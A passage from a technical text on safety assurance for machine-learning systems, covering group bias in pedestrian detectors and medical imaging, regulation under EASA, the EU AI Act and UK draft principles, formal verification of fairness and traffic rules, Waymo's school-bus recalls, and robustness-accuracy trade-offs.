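Groups that no discrimination law mentions can also matter for safety. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors, including versions of the recent YOLOv12, on about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities, and grouped the pedestrians by posture. The detectors did worse on people with their legs together, people with straight arms and people seen from the side. The last result matters most for safety, because a person crossing in front of the car usually appears from the side. Hiding the legs, as a parked car does, reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body.

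With so many pedestrians, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so they also reported how large each difference was. Miss rates depended heavily on the score threshold. One detector, ALFNet, missed 7% of pedestrians when every box counted and 61% when only boxes scoring at least 0.75 counted. Engineers should therefore measure each group's miss rate at the threshold the car will use.

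A vehicle that detects all pedestrians equally well may still treat them unequally, because the driving software also decides when to give way. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests general-purpose language and vision-language models for racial and gender biases that earlier research found in human drivers. An emergency brake that follows a fixed time-to-collision rule avoids these yielding biases, but a self-driving car that learned from human driving might not.

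### Missed disease in chest X-rays

In 2021 Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained networks on three large public collections of chest X-rays from the United States. Among patients who had a disease, the networks wrongly reported "no finding" more often for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The rate was higher still for some combinations of these groups, such as Hispanic women. This error is a safety matter because a patient wrongly reported as healthy may wait longer for treatment.

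Healthy patients in these groups tended to get fewer false alarms, which suggests that the networks were not simply less accurate for them. Mélanie Bernhardt, Charles Jones and Ben Glocker objected in 2022 that differences in disease prevalence and label quality could produce the same pattern. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. The objection is serious because the networks applied one threshold to groups with different rates of disease, but it matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the harm. If the threshold is the cause, the developer can adjust it, but if the labels are wrong, the developer needs new ones before anyone can measure the gap properly.

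Later work suggests that the problem is not limited to those networks. In 2025 Yuzhe Yang and colleagues tested vision-language models that had learned from X-rays and their written reports, using five datasets from different countries. Compared with board-certified radiologists, the models missed disease more often in disadvantaged groups, especially those defined by more than one trait, such as Black women. The comparison with radiologists makes it less likely that these patients' images were simply harder to read. Yang and colleagues had also found in 2024 that models corrected for fairness at one hospital often lost the benefit at another. A hospital that buys such a tool should therefore repeat the group tests on its own patients.

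### The pulse oximeter as a precedent

Systems without machine learning can also have unequal error rates. A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Most oximeters use a fixed formula that the manufacturer fits to measurements from volunteers. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, so a formula fitted mainly to light-skinned volunteers can be wrong for people with darker skin, much as a neural network can be wrong for people who are rare in its training data.

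In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings from hospital patients with blood tests. Doctors would usually find a reading of 92% to 96% reassuring, but at the University of Michigan the true oxygen saturation was below 88% for 11.7% of such readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. Hospitals had used these devices for decades, and a test result averaged over all volunteers did not show this difference.

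The FDA's 2013 guidance asked manufacturers for at least ten volunteers, at least two of them (or 15%, if that was more) with dark skin, but two people are too few to reveal a difference of this kind. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA proposed at least 150 volunteers, with at least a quarter from each of three bands of skin tone, and a comparison of the device's errors across skin tones. Makers of learned components could copy this method directly, because it fixes the groups, their sizes and the comparison before the test begins.

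### How many cases each group needs

Testing by group requires many test cases. If the requirement allows one failure in 1,000 cases, engineers need about 3,000 cases without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the component meets it for one group. Three age bands, two sexes and two bands of skin tone make 12 groups, so the manufacturer needs about 36,000 cases in total. If one group makes up only 2% of pedestrians, a random sample would need about 150,000 people to include 3,000 from that group, so engineers will usually have to seek out members of small groups.

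A detector ten times better than required has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a failure in one group, but only a 3% chance of doing so in all 12 groups. If the test instead allows up to three failures in about 7,750 cases per group, the confidence stays at 95% and the same detector has a 91% chance of passing in all 12. This raises the total number of cases from 36,000 to 93,000.

Published datasets are far too small for this. Even if a detector had found all 591 children in the data of Li and colleagues, the result would have supported only the claim that its miss rate was below about 0.5%. A test with 100 people in one group will often find "no significant difference" even when a large one exists, so that finding is weak evidence of fairness. The manufacturer should have to show that each group's miss rate is below the limit, at a stated confidence level.

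Engineers can reduce the amount of test data they need by choosing groups according to the hazard. Children, wheelchair users and people who have fallen look different on camera and may be at greater risk in a collision, so tests should include large samples of them. For other groups, engineers might first run a smaller test for large differences, then a full test if they find any. Formal verification helps little here because nobody can mathematically describe the set of all images of children.

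### Bias as a safety matter in EASA's guidance

EASA treats fairness mainly as part of safety. Under objective ET-04, applicants should avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias in the data and the trained model, but only where that bias could harm the system's performance and safety. EASA suggests that applicants comply by making everyone involved in development aware of the problem, for instance through a policy, procedures or controls. The objective does not specify any groups, error rates or limits.

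An applicant first checks whether the system could affect diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. If not, the applicant records that conclusion and needs to do nothing more under this heading. This is reasonable for most aircraft systems. A network that detects runways, for example, makes no distinction between people. However, a speech recogniser in air traffic control might misunderstand pilots with certain accents. EASA covers that case separately in its data requirements, under which datasets should reflect the diversity of users where relevant.

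ET-04 is weak because a developer can be aware of bias and still ship a biased model. For a component that affects people unequally, an assessor would need to rely on EASA's other objectives, such as those on safety requirements and representative data, and ask for results for each group.

### Discrimination and sensitive data in the EU AI Act

The AI Act goes further than EASA. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used.

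The two approaches differ when every group is within the safety limit. Suppose a diagnostic tool is allowed to miss up to 5% of cases, and it misses 1% in one ethnic group and 2% in another. An applicant following EASA's reasoning could argue that the difference does not affect safety. Under Article 10, the provider would still have to consider whether the difference is prohibited discrimination. For age, the article's reference to health and safety may protect people better than its reference to discrimination, because the EU's main directive against age discrimination covers employment, not products. The Act sets no maximum difference between groups.

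Providers cannot test for ethnic bias without knowing, or at least estimating, which group people belong to. EU data protection law forbids companies to process data on ethnic origin or health unless an exception applies. Age and sex are personal data but are not in this specially protected category. The original Article 10(5) made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed specially protected data to detect and correct bias.

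As Orrick explains, the 2026 amendment widened that exception to cover bias detection and correction in AI models and systems more generally. The processing must be strictly necessary, and companies must first consider whether synthetic or non-sensitive data would be enough. They must also restrict access, replace names with codes, limit onward sharing and delete the data in good time. The amendment permits bias testing but does not require it, so the duty to examine data still comes from Article 10 and applies only to high-risk systems.

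These duties begin in August 2028 for the maker of a radiotherapy machine. Because cars are largely exempt from the Act, Article 10 does not require the maker of the braking system to look for bias, and the company probably cannot rely on the Act's exception for sensitive data either. It would need another legal basis under data protection law, such as the explicit consent of volunteers. It can still label pedestrians by apparent age, and the evidence of a problem is strongest for comparisons by age.

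### Britain's draft principles for self-driving vehicles

Britain plans to treat fairness in self-driving vehicles as a matter of how risk is shared among road users. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for deciding whether a self-driving vehicle may use public roads. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes ten. Principle 6 calls for self-driving vehicles to improve road safety for all, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Principle 7 requires them to interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision, and mentions children, older adults and disabled people among others.

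Principle 6 concerns increases in risk, not differences in benefit. If self-driving cars cut injuries by 80% among adult pedestrians and by 10% among children, neither group's risk has increased, so the cars could satisfy the principle even though children gain much less. If total injuries fell because a 40% drop among adults outweighed a 10% rise among children, the cars would probably breach it. The word "disproportionate" is open to argument, because a manufacturer could claim that a small increase in risk for one group is proportionate to a large gain for everyone else.

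It is also unclear how specific the principle's groups of people should be. The consultation gives cyclists and pedestrians as examples, and the draft mentions neither sex nor skin tone. Many respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted more detail. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summary of responses reports that, of the 59 who answered the question, 85% supported a principle on equality and fairness and 10% opposed it. Some opponents argued that the forthcoming UN rules already covered the subject, and others that fairness had nothing to do with road safety. The hypothetical test in which 20% of children went undetected is enough to answer the second objection.

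Respondents also questioned whether the cars would recognise wheelchair users, people with guide dogs and people who move in unusual ways. None of the 65 organisations that replied was a disability group. Some respondents proposed recording the protected characteristics of people involved in collisions, so that the government could see whether any group is disproportionately affected.

The Department for Transport decided against a numerical safety target, partly because early deployments will be too small for statistically significant conclusions. Each group within the total will provide even less data, so evidence of fairness before authorisation will have to come mainly from simulation, track tests and trials. According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and the government intends to put the final principles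 before Parliament in 2027.

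## Proving fairness, traffic rules and whole-system safety

Simulation and trials can only sample the situations a vehicle will meet, whereas a proof covers every case in a stated set. To prove that a system meets a requirement, engineers first have to write the requirement as a mathematical property. They can do this for one kind of fairness, many traffic rules and vehicle motion, provided the inputs have a clear meaning.

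### Individual fairness as a kind of robustness

In the version that verifiers use, individual fairness means that a protected attribute, such as sex or race, must not affect the output. Let *s* be the protected attribute and *x* everything else the model knows about a person. The model *f* is individually fair if

*f*(*x*, *s*₁) = *f*(*x*, *s*₂) for every *x*, *s*₁ and *s*₂

Individual fairness resembles robustness, but it covers every possible person rather than only the inputs close to one chosen input. The verifier therefore has to analyse two copies of the network at once, one for each of the two people being compared (Biswas and Rajan, 2022, *Fairify*).

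Suppose a hospital model gives patients a severity score from 0 to 10, adds 0.5 for men, and treats anyone whose total is above 6 as urgent. A man who scores 5.8 before the addition is urgent, but a woman with the same score is not. A check around a patient who scores 3 would find nothing wrong, because sex makes no difference there, yet a single unfair pair anywhere refutes the fairness property.

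Biswas and Rajan tested 25 networks for fairness. The networks have 10 to 318 neurons and predict income, credit risk or interest in a bank product from 13 to 20 facts about a person. A general-purpose solver reached a verdict on only one of them in 30 hours. Biswas and Rajan's tool, Fairify, divides the possible inputs into regions and removes neurons that are inactive within a region. It reached a verdict on 19 networks within half an hour each and on three more within an hour. All 22 were unfair, and the other three remained undecided.

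The results for separate regions are more useful. In one credit network, Fairify proved 199 of 201 regions fair and found unfair pairs in the other two, so a bank could refer applicants in those two regions to a human. But the share of regions proved fair can differ from the share of real applicants who fall in them. For example, one unfair pair from the census data consists of two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week, and very few such people exist.

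### What a fairness proof leaves out

A developer can satisfy the definition by deleting the protected attribute from the input, which removes the need for a verifier, but the model can still do harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a US healthcare model that used the cost of past care to measure how ill patients were. Less had been spent on Black patients with the same illnesses, so the model underestimated their needs. It was still individually fair in this sense because it did not use race as an input. Deleting an attribute can also be medically unsound, since age is relevant to predicting sepsis.

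A stricter version allows the two people to differ slightly in other ways. It might require the same output for a man and a woman up to five years apart in age. This is too strict over the whole input domain, because the model would have to treat a man of 40 like a woman of 45, that woman like a man of 50, and so on, so age could not affect the output at all.

Verifiers can avoid this by checking only inputs close to those of particular people. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reports the share of inputs for which it can certify fairness. In 2020 Anian Ruoss and colleagues built the check into training with a method they called certified fair representations. One network, the encoder, learns to give similar people nearly identical codes, and a verifier bounds how far apart those codes can be. A second network makes the decision from the code, and the verifier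 proves that its output is constant within that distance. Together the two proofs show that similar people get the same decision.

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, object that such guarantees are local, computationally expensive and tied to particular network designs. They start instead from a provably fair network, such as one that gives everyone the same answer, and train it only with updates that preserve fairness. Their guarantee covers every input but, like deleting the attribute, doesn't stop the finished network from relying on a proxy such as a postcode. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents a tool that finds unfair pairs well but can rarely rule them out, because the number of calculation paths through a network grows too quickly.

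### Group fairness and the population

Group fairness concerns rates, which depend on who is in each group. Suppose engineers could prove that a detector finds every pedestrian at least 1.2 metres tall and misses everyone shorter. The same network, with the same proof, might miss 40% of children outside a primary school and almost none outside a secondary school.

A proof of group fairness therefore needs a population model, which gives the probability of each kind of input within each group. In 2017 Aws Albarghouthi and colleagues built FairSquare, a verifier that takes a decision program and a population model and tries to prove that the groups' rates meet a stated limit. The proof applies only to the modelled population, so it doesn't establish fairness for the real one if the model is wrong. For a pedestrian detector, a population model would have to describe the images of all children,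 which is as hard as specifying the detector.

Cano Córdoba avoids part of this problem by enforcing group fairness while the system is in use. A "fairness shield" monitors a sequence of decisions and changes some of them, at the lowest expected cost, so that the difference between groups is within a limit after a fixed number of decisions. This could suit a bank, but it cannot equalise a pedestrian detector's miss rates across groups, because the system does not know during use which pedestrians it has missed.

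### Why a camera image has no attribute to vary

In a table of loan applicants, a verifier can change the entry for sex and keep the others. The same edit isn't possible in a camera image, because no single pixel value records a pedestrian's age or skin tone. Changing the skin tone alters many pixels by amounts that depend on the light. Turning an adult into a child changes height, proportions and probably clothing, and there is no single correct image of the same person as a child. Biswas and Rajan therefore limit their method to tables and leave images to other approaches.

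One such approach varies the input of a generator network instead of the pixels. In 2022 Momchil Peychev and colleagues found directions in that input that change an attribute of a face, such as its skin tone, and used randomised smoothing to certify that a classifier's output stays the same along them. If the generator also lightens the background whenever it lightens the skin, the certificate covers the two changes together rather than skin tone alone. Measured miss rates for real children are much better evidence of an emergency brake's fairness than such a certificate.

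### Traffic rules in temporal logic

A car must also obey traffic rules. Many of these rules concern things a planner already represents, such as positions, speeds and lanes, so engineers can write them in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "until" and "within three seconds" to ordinary logic. In 2020, Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues translated German motorway rules this way. They had to include exceptions, such as a short period to restore a safe distance after another car cuts in.

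Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. They may proceed when the bus moves off, its driver waves them on or the signals stop. In temporal logic, this becomes

always (*A* → (*S* unless *R*))

Here *A* means that the car is approaching a stopped school bus with active signals, *S* that the car does not pass the bus, and *R* that one of the three releases has occurred. The rule uses "unless" because, in standard temporal logic, "*S* until *R*" also requires *R* to happen eventually. With "until", a car waiting behind a bus with a jammed signal would break the rule.

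To translate the statute into a formula, engineers must settle questions that it leaves open, such as the distance at which a car counts as "approaching" and what a car must do if it is already level with the bus when the lights come on. A court might answer these questions differently, so a car proven to obey the formula could still break the law, and a lawyer should review the formula.

### The safe-distance formula

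German law requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop if the car ahead brakes suddenly. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, gives such rules a numerical form. The minimum distance is

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / (2*b*ᵣ) − *v*𝒻² / (2*b*𝒻)

*v*ᵣ and *v*𝒻 are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the rear car's reaction time, and *a* is its maximum acceleration before it reacts. *b*ᵣ is the minimum braking the rear car is sure to achieve, and *b*𝒻 is the maximum braking expected of the front car.

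Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to react and may accelerate at 2 m/s² in that time. It then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². During the reaction time, the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/8 = 55.1 metres to stop, which makes 65.4 metres in total. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres, so the rear car must start at least 40.4 metres behind.

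The rear car is never slower than the front car during this manoeuvre, so the gap is smallest at the end. If it is not negative then, the cars have not collided at any point. This is a complete proof for two cars in one lane, but the distance depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Rear car also brakes at 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| Reaction takes 1 second | 56.5 m |
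| Rear car manages only 3 m/s² on a wet road | 58.8 m |
| Sensor reports the front car's speed as 22 m/s instead of 20 | 35.1 m |

In the last row, the planner applies the formula correctly but still follows more than five metres too closely. The proof also does not cover a front car that hits a fallen tree and stops much faster than any brakes could stop it. A 2022 standard, IEEE 2846, lists the assumptions that developers of such models should make explicit but does not set their values, so a manufacturer that chooses optimistic braking figures can produce a safety proof for a dangerous following distance.

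### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In September 2025, driverless taxis operated by Waymo began driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation. In the incident NHTSA described, a taxi stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove past the extended stop arm.

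In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the fault to a new release that changed how its software predicted other road users' intentions. The software was designed not to obstruct "priority vehicles", including school buses, and after the change it sometimes treated a waiting Waymo car as being in the bus's way and moved it on. Waymo's explanation does not mention any failure to detect a bus. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed a correction that prioritises staying stopped over clearing the way, and in December it recalled all 3,067 affected systems. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

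Formal verification is good at finding a conflict like this between two rules. If the planner is simple enough to analyse, an engineer could use a verifier to search for any situation in which the planner drives on even though its inputs show active stop signals. Road testing finds such conflicts slowly. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the 12 citations came within about seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles.

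The correction did not end the violations. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus with its lights flashing and both stop arms out, then sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while students were boarding. A planner proved to obey the Texas rule could have done the same, because the proof would assume that the answer was true.

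Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. NHTSA has not yet determined their causes, so it is unclear how many resemble the January incident.

According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. That is possible, since five human drivers passed the same bus in Austin. But the Texas rule applies to every encounter, so a car that breaks it less often than people do still does not comply.

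A rule that begins with "always" requires very reliable perception. Suppose a car checks the bus's signals ten times a second during a 20-second stop, and each check has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly reporting them as off. The chance of at least one wrong report is 18%. Flashing lights are also dark between flashes, so a single image may correctly show no light while the signal is active. Engineers therefore need a perception requirement for every condition in the formula, and a default for doubtful cases. Here the default should be to stay stopped, because an unnecessary wait does much less harm than a premature start.

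Other conditions are even harder to perceive. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo announced two more recalls in November 2026. The cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. "Obey a police officer's signal" can be written as a short formula, but to follow it the car has to recognise that someone is an officer and is signalling to it. Waymo has paused freeway trips, which narrows the ODD without requiring the company to prove anything about perception.

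### Closed-loop verification

Even with perfect perception, a correct command may come too late. Suppose a network provably commands full braking whenever a stationary obstacle is within 40 metres. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop, so if it starts braking at 40 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s (32 km/h), although the network has satisfied the proven property.

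Closed-loop verification covers the network and the vehicle's motion together. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, such as a range of distances and speeds, and bounds the commands the network could give for them. It then uses equations of motion to calculate a set containing every state that could follow, and repeats the process for each time step. If none of the sets contains a collision, the system is safe for the period analysed. However, the bounds at each step are slightly too wide, and the excess accumulates. After many steps, the set may be so large that it includes collisions that could never happen.

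In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters between aircraft, including how the aircraft move, which earlier proofs about the ACAS Xu networks had not covered. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, which left a finite number of cases, and worked backwards from collisions to find the positions that could lead to them. They favoured the system by assuming that its sensors were perfect, its own aircraft followed advice instantly, and the other aircraft flew straight.

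Bak and Tran showed that the system was still unsafe. Whenever the proof failed, they made the grid finer, until they found collisions that also occurred without any rounding. The finding applies to the early prototype networks that researchers use as a benchmark, not to ACAS Xu as installed in aircraft, but it gives assessors a strong reason to reject a list of verified local properties as proof that a controller avoids collisions.

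### Assumptions about an open world

Bak and Tran could examine every encounter because they assumed the other aircraft flies straight. A proof about a street needs similar assumptions about everything that might appear there, and test results cannot replace those assumptions.

Suppose a detector has classified a million test images correctly and now receives three new ones, each of which may or may not contain a pedestrian. Eight combinations of correct answers are possible, all consistent with the test results. Whatever the detector answers, it will be right about all three images in one combination and wrong about all three in another, and logic alone cannot rule out the second. David Wolpert proved general versions of this argument, known as "no free lunch" theorems, in 1996.

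The real world is regular enough that people look much the same from one street to the next, and detectors do work on new images. This is a good reason to expect generalisation, but the evidence is empirical and is weakest where the world changes. A proof has to state the regularity as an assumption, for example that new images come from the same distribution as the test images. Kroll and colleagues make a similar point about specifications, whose correctness depends on anticipating the full range of conditions in use.

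Some assumptions are much safer than others. The assumption that no pedestrian runs faster than 13 m/s will hold on any street, because even the best sprinters are slower. The assumption that next winter's images will resemble last winter's may fail without anyone noticing. Engineers should base proofs on physical limits where they can, and use runtime monitors to check the weaker assumptions.

### The specification gap

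The specification gap is the difference between what people want from a system and the property that engineers can write down, and faster verifiers do not narrow it. People want fair treatment, but verifiers check whether changing one column of the input changes the output. In aircraft collision avoidance, researchers first proved properties of individual pieces of advice, not that aircraft would avoid colliding. The gap is widest for pedestrian detection, because nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels.

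Kroll and colleagues argue that safety depends on the whole system of people, organisations and technology, and that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. They consider robustness and fairness scores necessary but not sufficient to establish safety. The Austin incident supports this view because one of the events leading to it was a remote assistant in another state answering a question wrongly. A proof could cover the assistant's possible answers, but it could not explain why the assistant gave the wrong one.

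Sanjit Seshia and colleagues have suggested a way to make proofs useful even when nobody can specify perception completely. Engineers state the requirement for the whole vehicle, such as keeping a safe distance from any object, and work out what perception must deliver for the planner to meet it. In the RSS example, if perception may be wrong by up to 1 metre about the gap and 1 m/s about the front car's speed, the planner must allow for a front car travelling at 19 m/s, which raises the minimum distance to 42.8 metres. The possible error in the gap raises it to 43.8 metres.

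If perception stays within those limits and the assumptions about braking hold, the planner provably avoids hitting the car ahead. If tests show that perception exceeds the limits in at most one encounter in 10,000, collisions with the car ahead can't be more frequent than that. Engineers still need the large test, but it only has to measure perception errors, and they don't have to repeat it each time they change the planner.

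Engineers can also leave a complicated planner unverified and prove the safety of a simpler function that can override it. Cano Córdoba built such "safety shields" for simulated cars. A shield blocks any command that would leave the car without a guaranteed way to avoid a collision. Some of these shields also allow for delayed observations, which matters because a car at 20 m/s moves four metres in 0.2 seconds.

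Accidents suggest this work is worthwhile. In Tempe, the sensors detected the woman with the bicycle in time, but the software failed to plan for her. A verified rule about any object that might enter the car's path would have applied whether or not the software classified her as a pedestrian. Waymo's first fault with school buses was also in planning. But a shield that relies on the same camera as the planner cannot protect someone the camera missed, so it also needs a radar or another independent sensor.

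## Resolving conflicts between the requirements

A shield or a second sensor can make up for some of a detector's weaknesses, but engineers still have to choose which detector to install. The choice is hard because training that improves robustness can lower accuracy, make the detector perform worse in new surroundings or widen the performance gap between groups. Writing the requirements in a common mathematical form makes it easier to see where these conflicts come from.

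### One formula for three requirements

Let the loss ℓ be 1 when a model *f* gives the wrong answer for an image *x* with label *y*, and 0 when it gives the right one. Each requirement then limits a quantity of the form

*R*(*f*) = max over *Q* in 𝒬 of E_*Q*[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)]

*Q* is a probability distribution over labelled images, such as those a car encounters in November, and E_*Q* is the average over *Q*. 𝒬 is the set of all distributions the engineers want to be prepared for, which the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) calls the ambiguity set. Distributionally robust optimisation is the search for the model with the smallest *R*.

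| Requirement | Distributions in the set | What *R* measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Only the one the test data come from | Ordinary error rate |
| Adversarial robustness | All that result from changing each image by at most *ε* | Error rate under the worst attack |
| Protection of every group | All possible mixtures of the groups | Error rate of the worst group |

The last row follows from arithmetic. The detector in the earlier example misses 3% of adults and 20% of children, so if children make up a share *s* of pedestrians, it misses 3% + 17% × *s* of all pedestrians. This rate is highest, at 20%, when all pedestrians are children. Engineers can also choose a set in between. If they know that children never exceed 30% of pedestrians on any route, the worst-case miss rate is 8.1%.

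Attacks and changes in the mix of people require different kinds of ambiguity set, because an attack alters the images while a new mix only changes how often each kind of image occurs. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) shows that sets based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples have to move, are closely related to adversarial training. Sets based on reweighting the examples lack this close connection. Engineers can combine the two kinds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) allows the mix of groups to change and the examples within each group to shift by an amount proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples in the group. With 9,000 adults and 1,000 children, the method would allow for a shift three times as large among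 the children, because it has fewer examples of them.

The formula also shows why some tension is unavoidable. With unlimited data, the model that minimises the average error has the lowest average error by definition, so a model chosen for any other purpose can at best equal it. How much accuracy is lost remains an open question. With limited data, a model trained for the worst case can have a lower average error than one trained to minimise that error, because preparing for the worst case sometimes stops a model from memorising accidental details.

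The usefulness of a small *R* depends on the set of distributions used to calculate it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) explains that the guarantee holds if the set contains the true distribution, but nobody can check that for next year's streets. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) warns that a very broad set can produce overly pessimistic models, fitted to implausible worst cases. The same paper points out that a low error for the worst group in training need not carry over to new data. Engineers should expect this problem most in small groups.

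Some requirements do not fit the formula. It covers a maximum miss rate for every group but not equality between groups. If the detector became worse at finding adults until it missed 20% of them too, the gap would disappear but *R* would still be 20%. No probability distribution represents the duty to keep records or submit to an assessment.

### Robustness and accuracy

The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training. At every step, the training program attacks the current images and adjusts the parameters to reduce errors on the attacked versions. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple task in which robustness necessarily reduces accuracy, however much training data is available.

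In their task, a classifier must use one strong clue and many weak ones to distinguish two equally common classes. The strong clue is +1 or −1 and points to the right class 95% of the time. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each an independent random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. A single weak clue has the correct sign only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000, however, has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak clues.

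An attacker who can change every number by 0.06 can shift their average from 0.03 to −0.03, making a classifier that relies on that average wrong 99.9% of the time. The attack barely changes the strong clue, so a classifier that uses only that clue is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

Classifiers that use both the strong and weak clues have the same problem. A classifier with 99% accuracy errs in 1% of all cases. The strong clue is misleading in 5% of cases, so the classifier errs in at most a fifth of those and must side with the weak clues in at least four-fifths of the cases where the two disagree. An attacker can create the same disagreement in the other 95% of cases by reversing the weak clues, and the classifier will then be right at most a fifth of the time. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. In general, accuracy under attack on this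 task is at most 19 times the ordinary error rate, so a classifier with 96% accuracy could keep up to 76% under attack.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes are not arranged like this. If images from different classes always lie at least 2*r* apart, a classifier could assign each image to the class that contains the nearest possible image. An image that an attacker moves by less than *r* would still be closest to its own class, so the classifier would be both perfectly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues measured these distances in four datasets. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the closest training images from different classes were 54 colour levels apart, while the usual attack changes each value by at most eight. The construction of Tsipras and colleagues has no such gap, because its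 weak clues can take any value in either class.

The reply shows that the conflict is not inevitable for every task, but this offers limited reassurance. Two photographs count as 54 levels apart if a single colour value in one pixel differs by that much, which is an easy test to pass. The proof also uses the set of all possible images in each class, which nobody has. The classes may not be separated at all in the cases that most concern safety engineers, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes at night.

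Yang and colleagues also trained networks and found that adversarial training caused a large loss of accuracy. On new CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary network was right 93.8% of the time, but 0% of the time under attack. An adversarially trained network was right 83.5% of the time, and 43.5% under attack. On the training images, it reached 99.8%, and about 93% under attack, so it had learned to be accurate and robust on familiar images but failed to generalise this to new ones. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the problem. In an experiment on photographs of house numbers, it raised accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. The loss of accuracy compared with ordinary training fell from 4.0 to 2.6 percentage points.

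Later methods have reduced the loss of accuracy but not eliminated it. *VanillaBench* compares robust models on the public leaderboard with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models are less accurate on unaltered images by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, 8.5 points on ImageNet at half that limit, and 17.5 points on a dataset with 100 classes. Only two of the 184 robust models with a match are more accurate than their match, each by about 0.4 points. About half the matches are approximate, but a loss remains on every benchmark when only exact matches are compared. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of attacked ones.

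Larger networks and more data are unlikely to close the gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained many networks of different sizes and extrapolated from the results. They predict that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, and that reaching this level with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. People also reached only about 90% in a small test, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer looked like the objects in their labels. Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from a fault in the benchmark, and a network could meet a 99% requirement at this attack strength only by giving labels that no longer match the images.

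Two studies from 2026 examine which training images cause the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that using weaker attacks in training on images the network only just classifies correctly improved ordinary accuracy and hardly affected robustness. They built a training method on this finding and report better results than 14 earlier methods, though only on small images. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the useful signal in hard examples is weaker than the attack. In this model, adding more hard examples to adversarial training makes the classifier more accurate on hard cases without an attack but less accurate under attack. Engineers who collect thousands of images of half-hidden pedestrians because a safety analysis requires them should therefore repeat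 their attack tests after training on those images.

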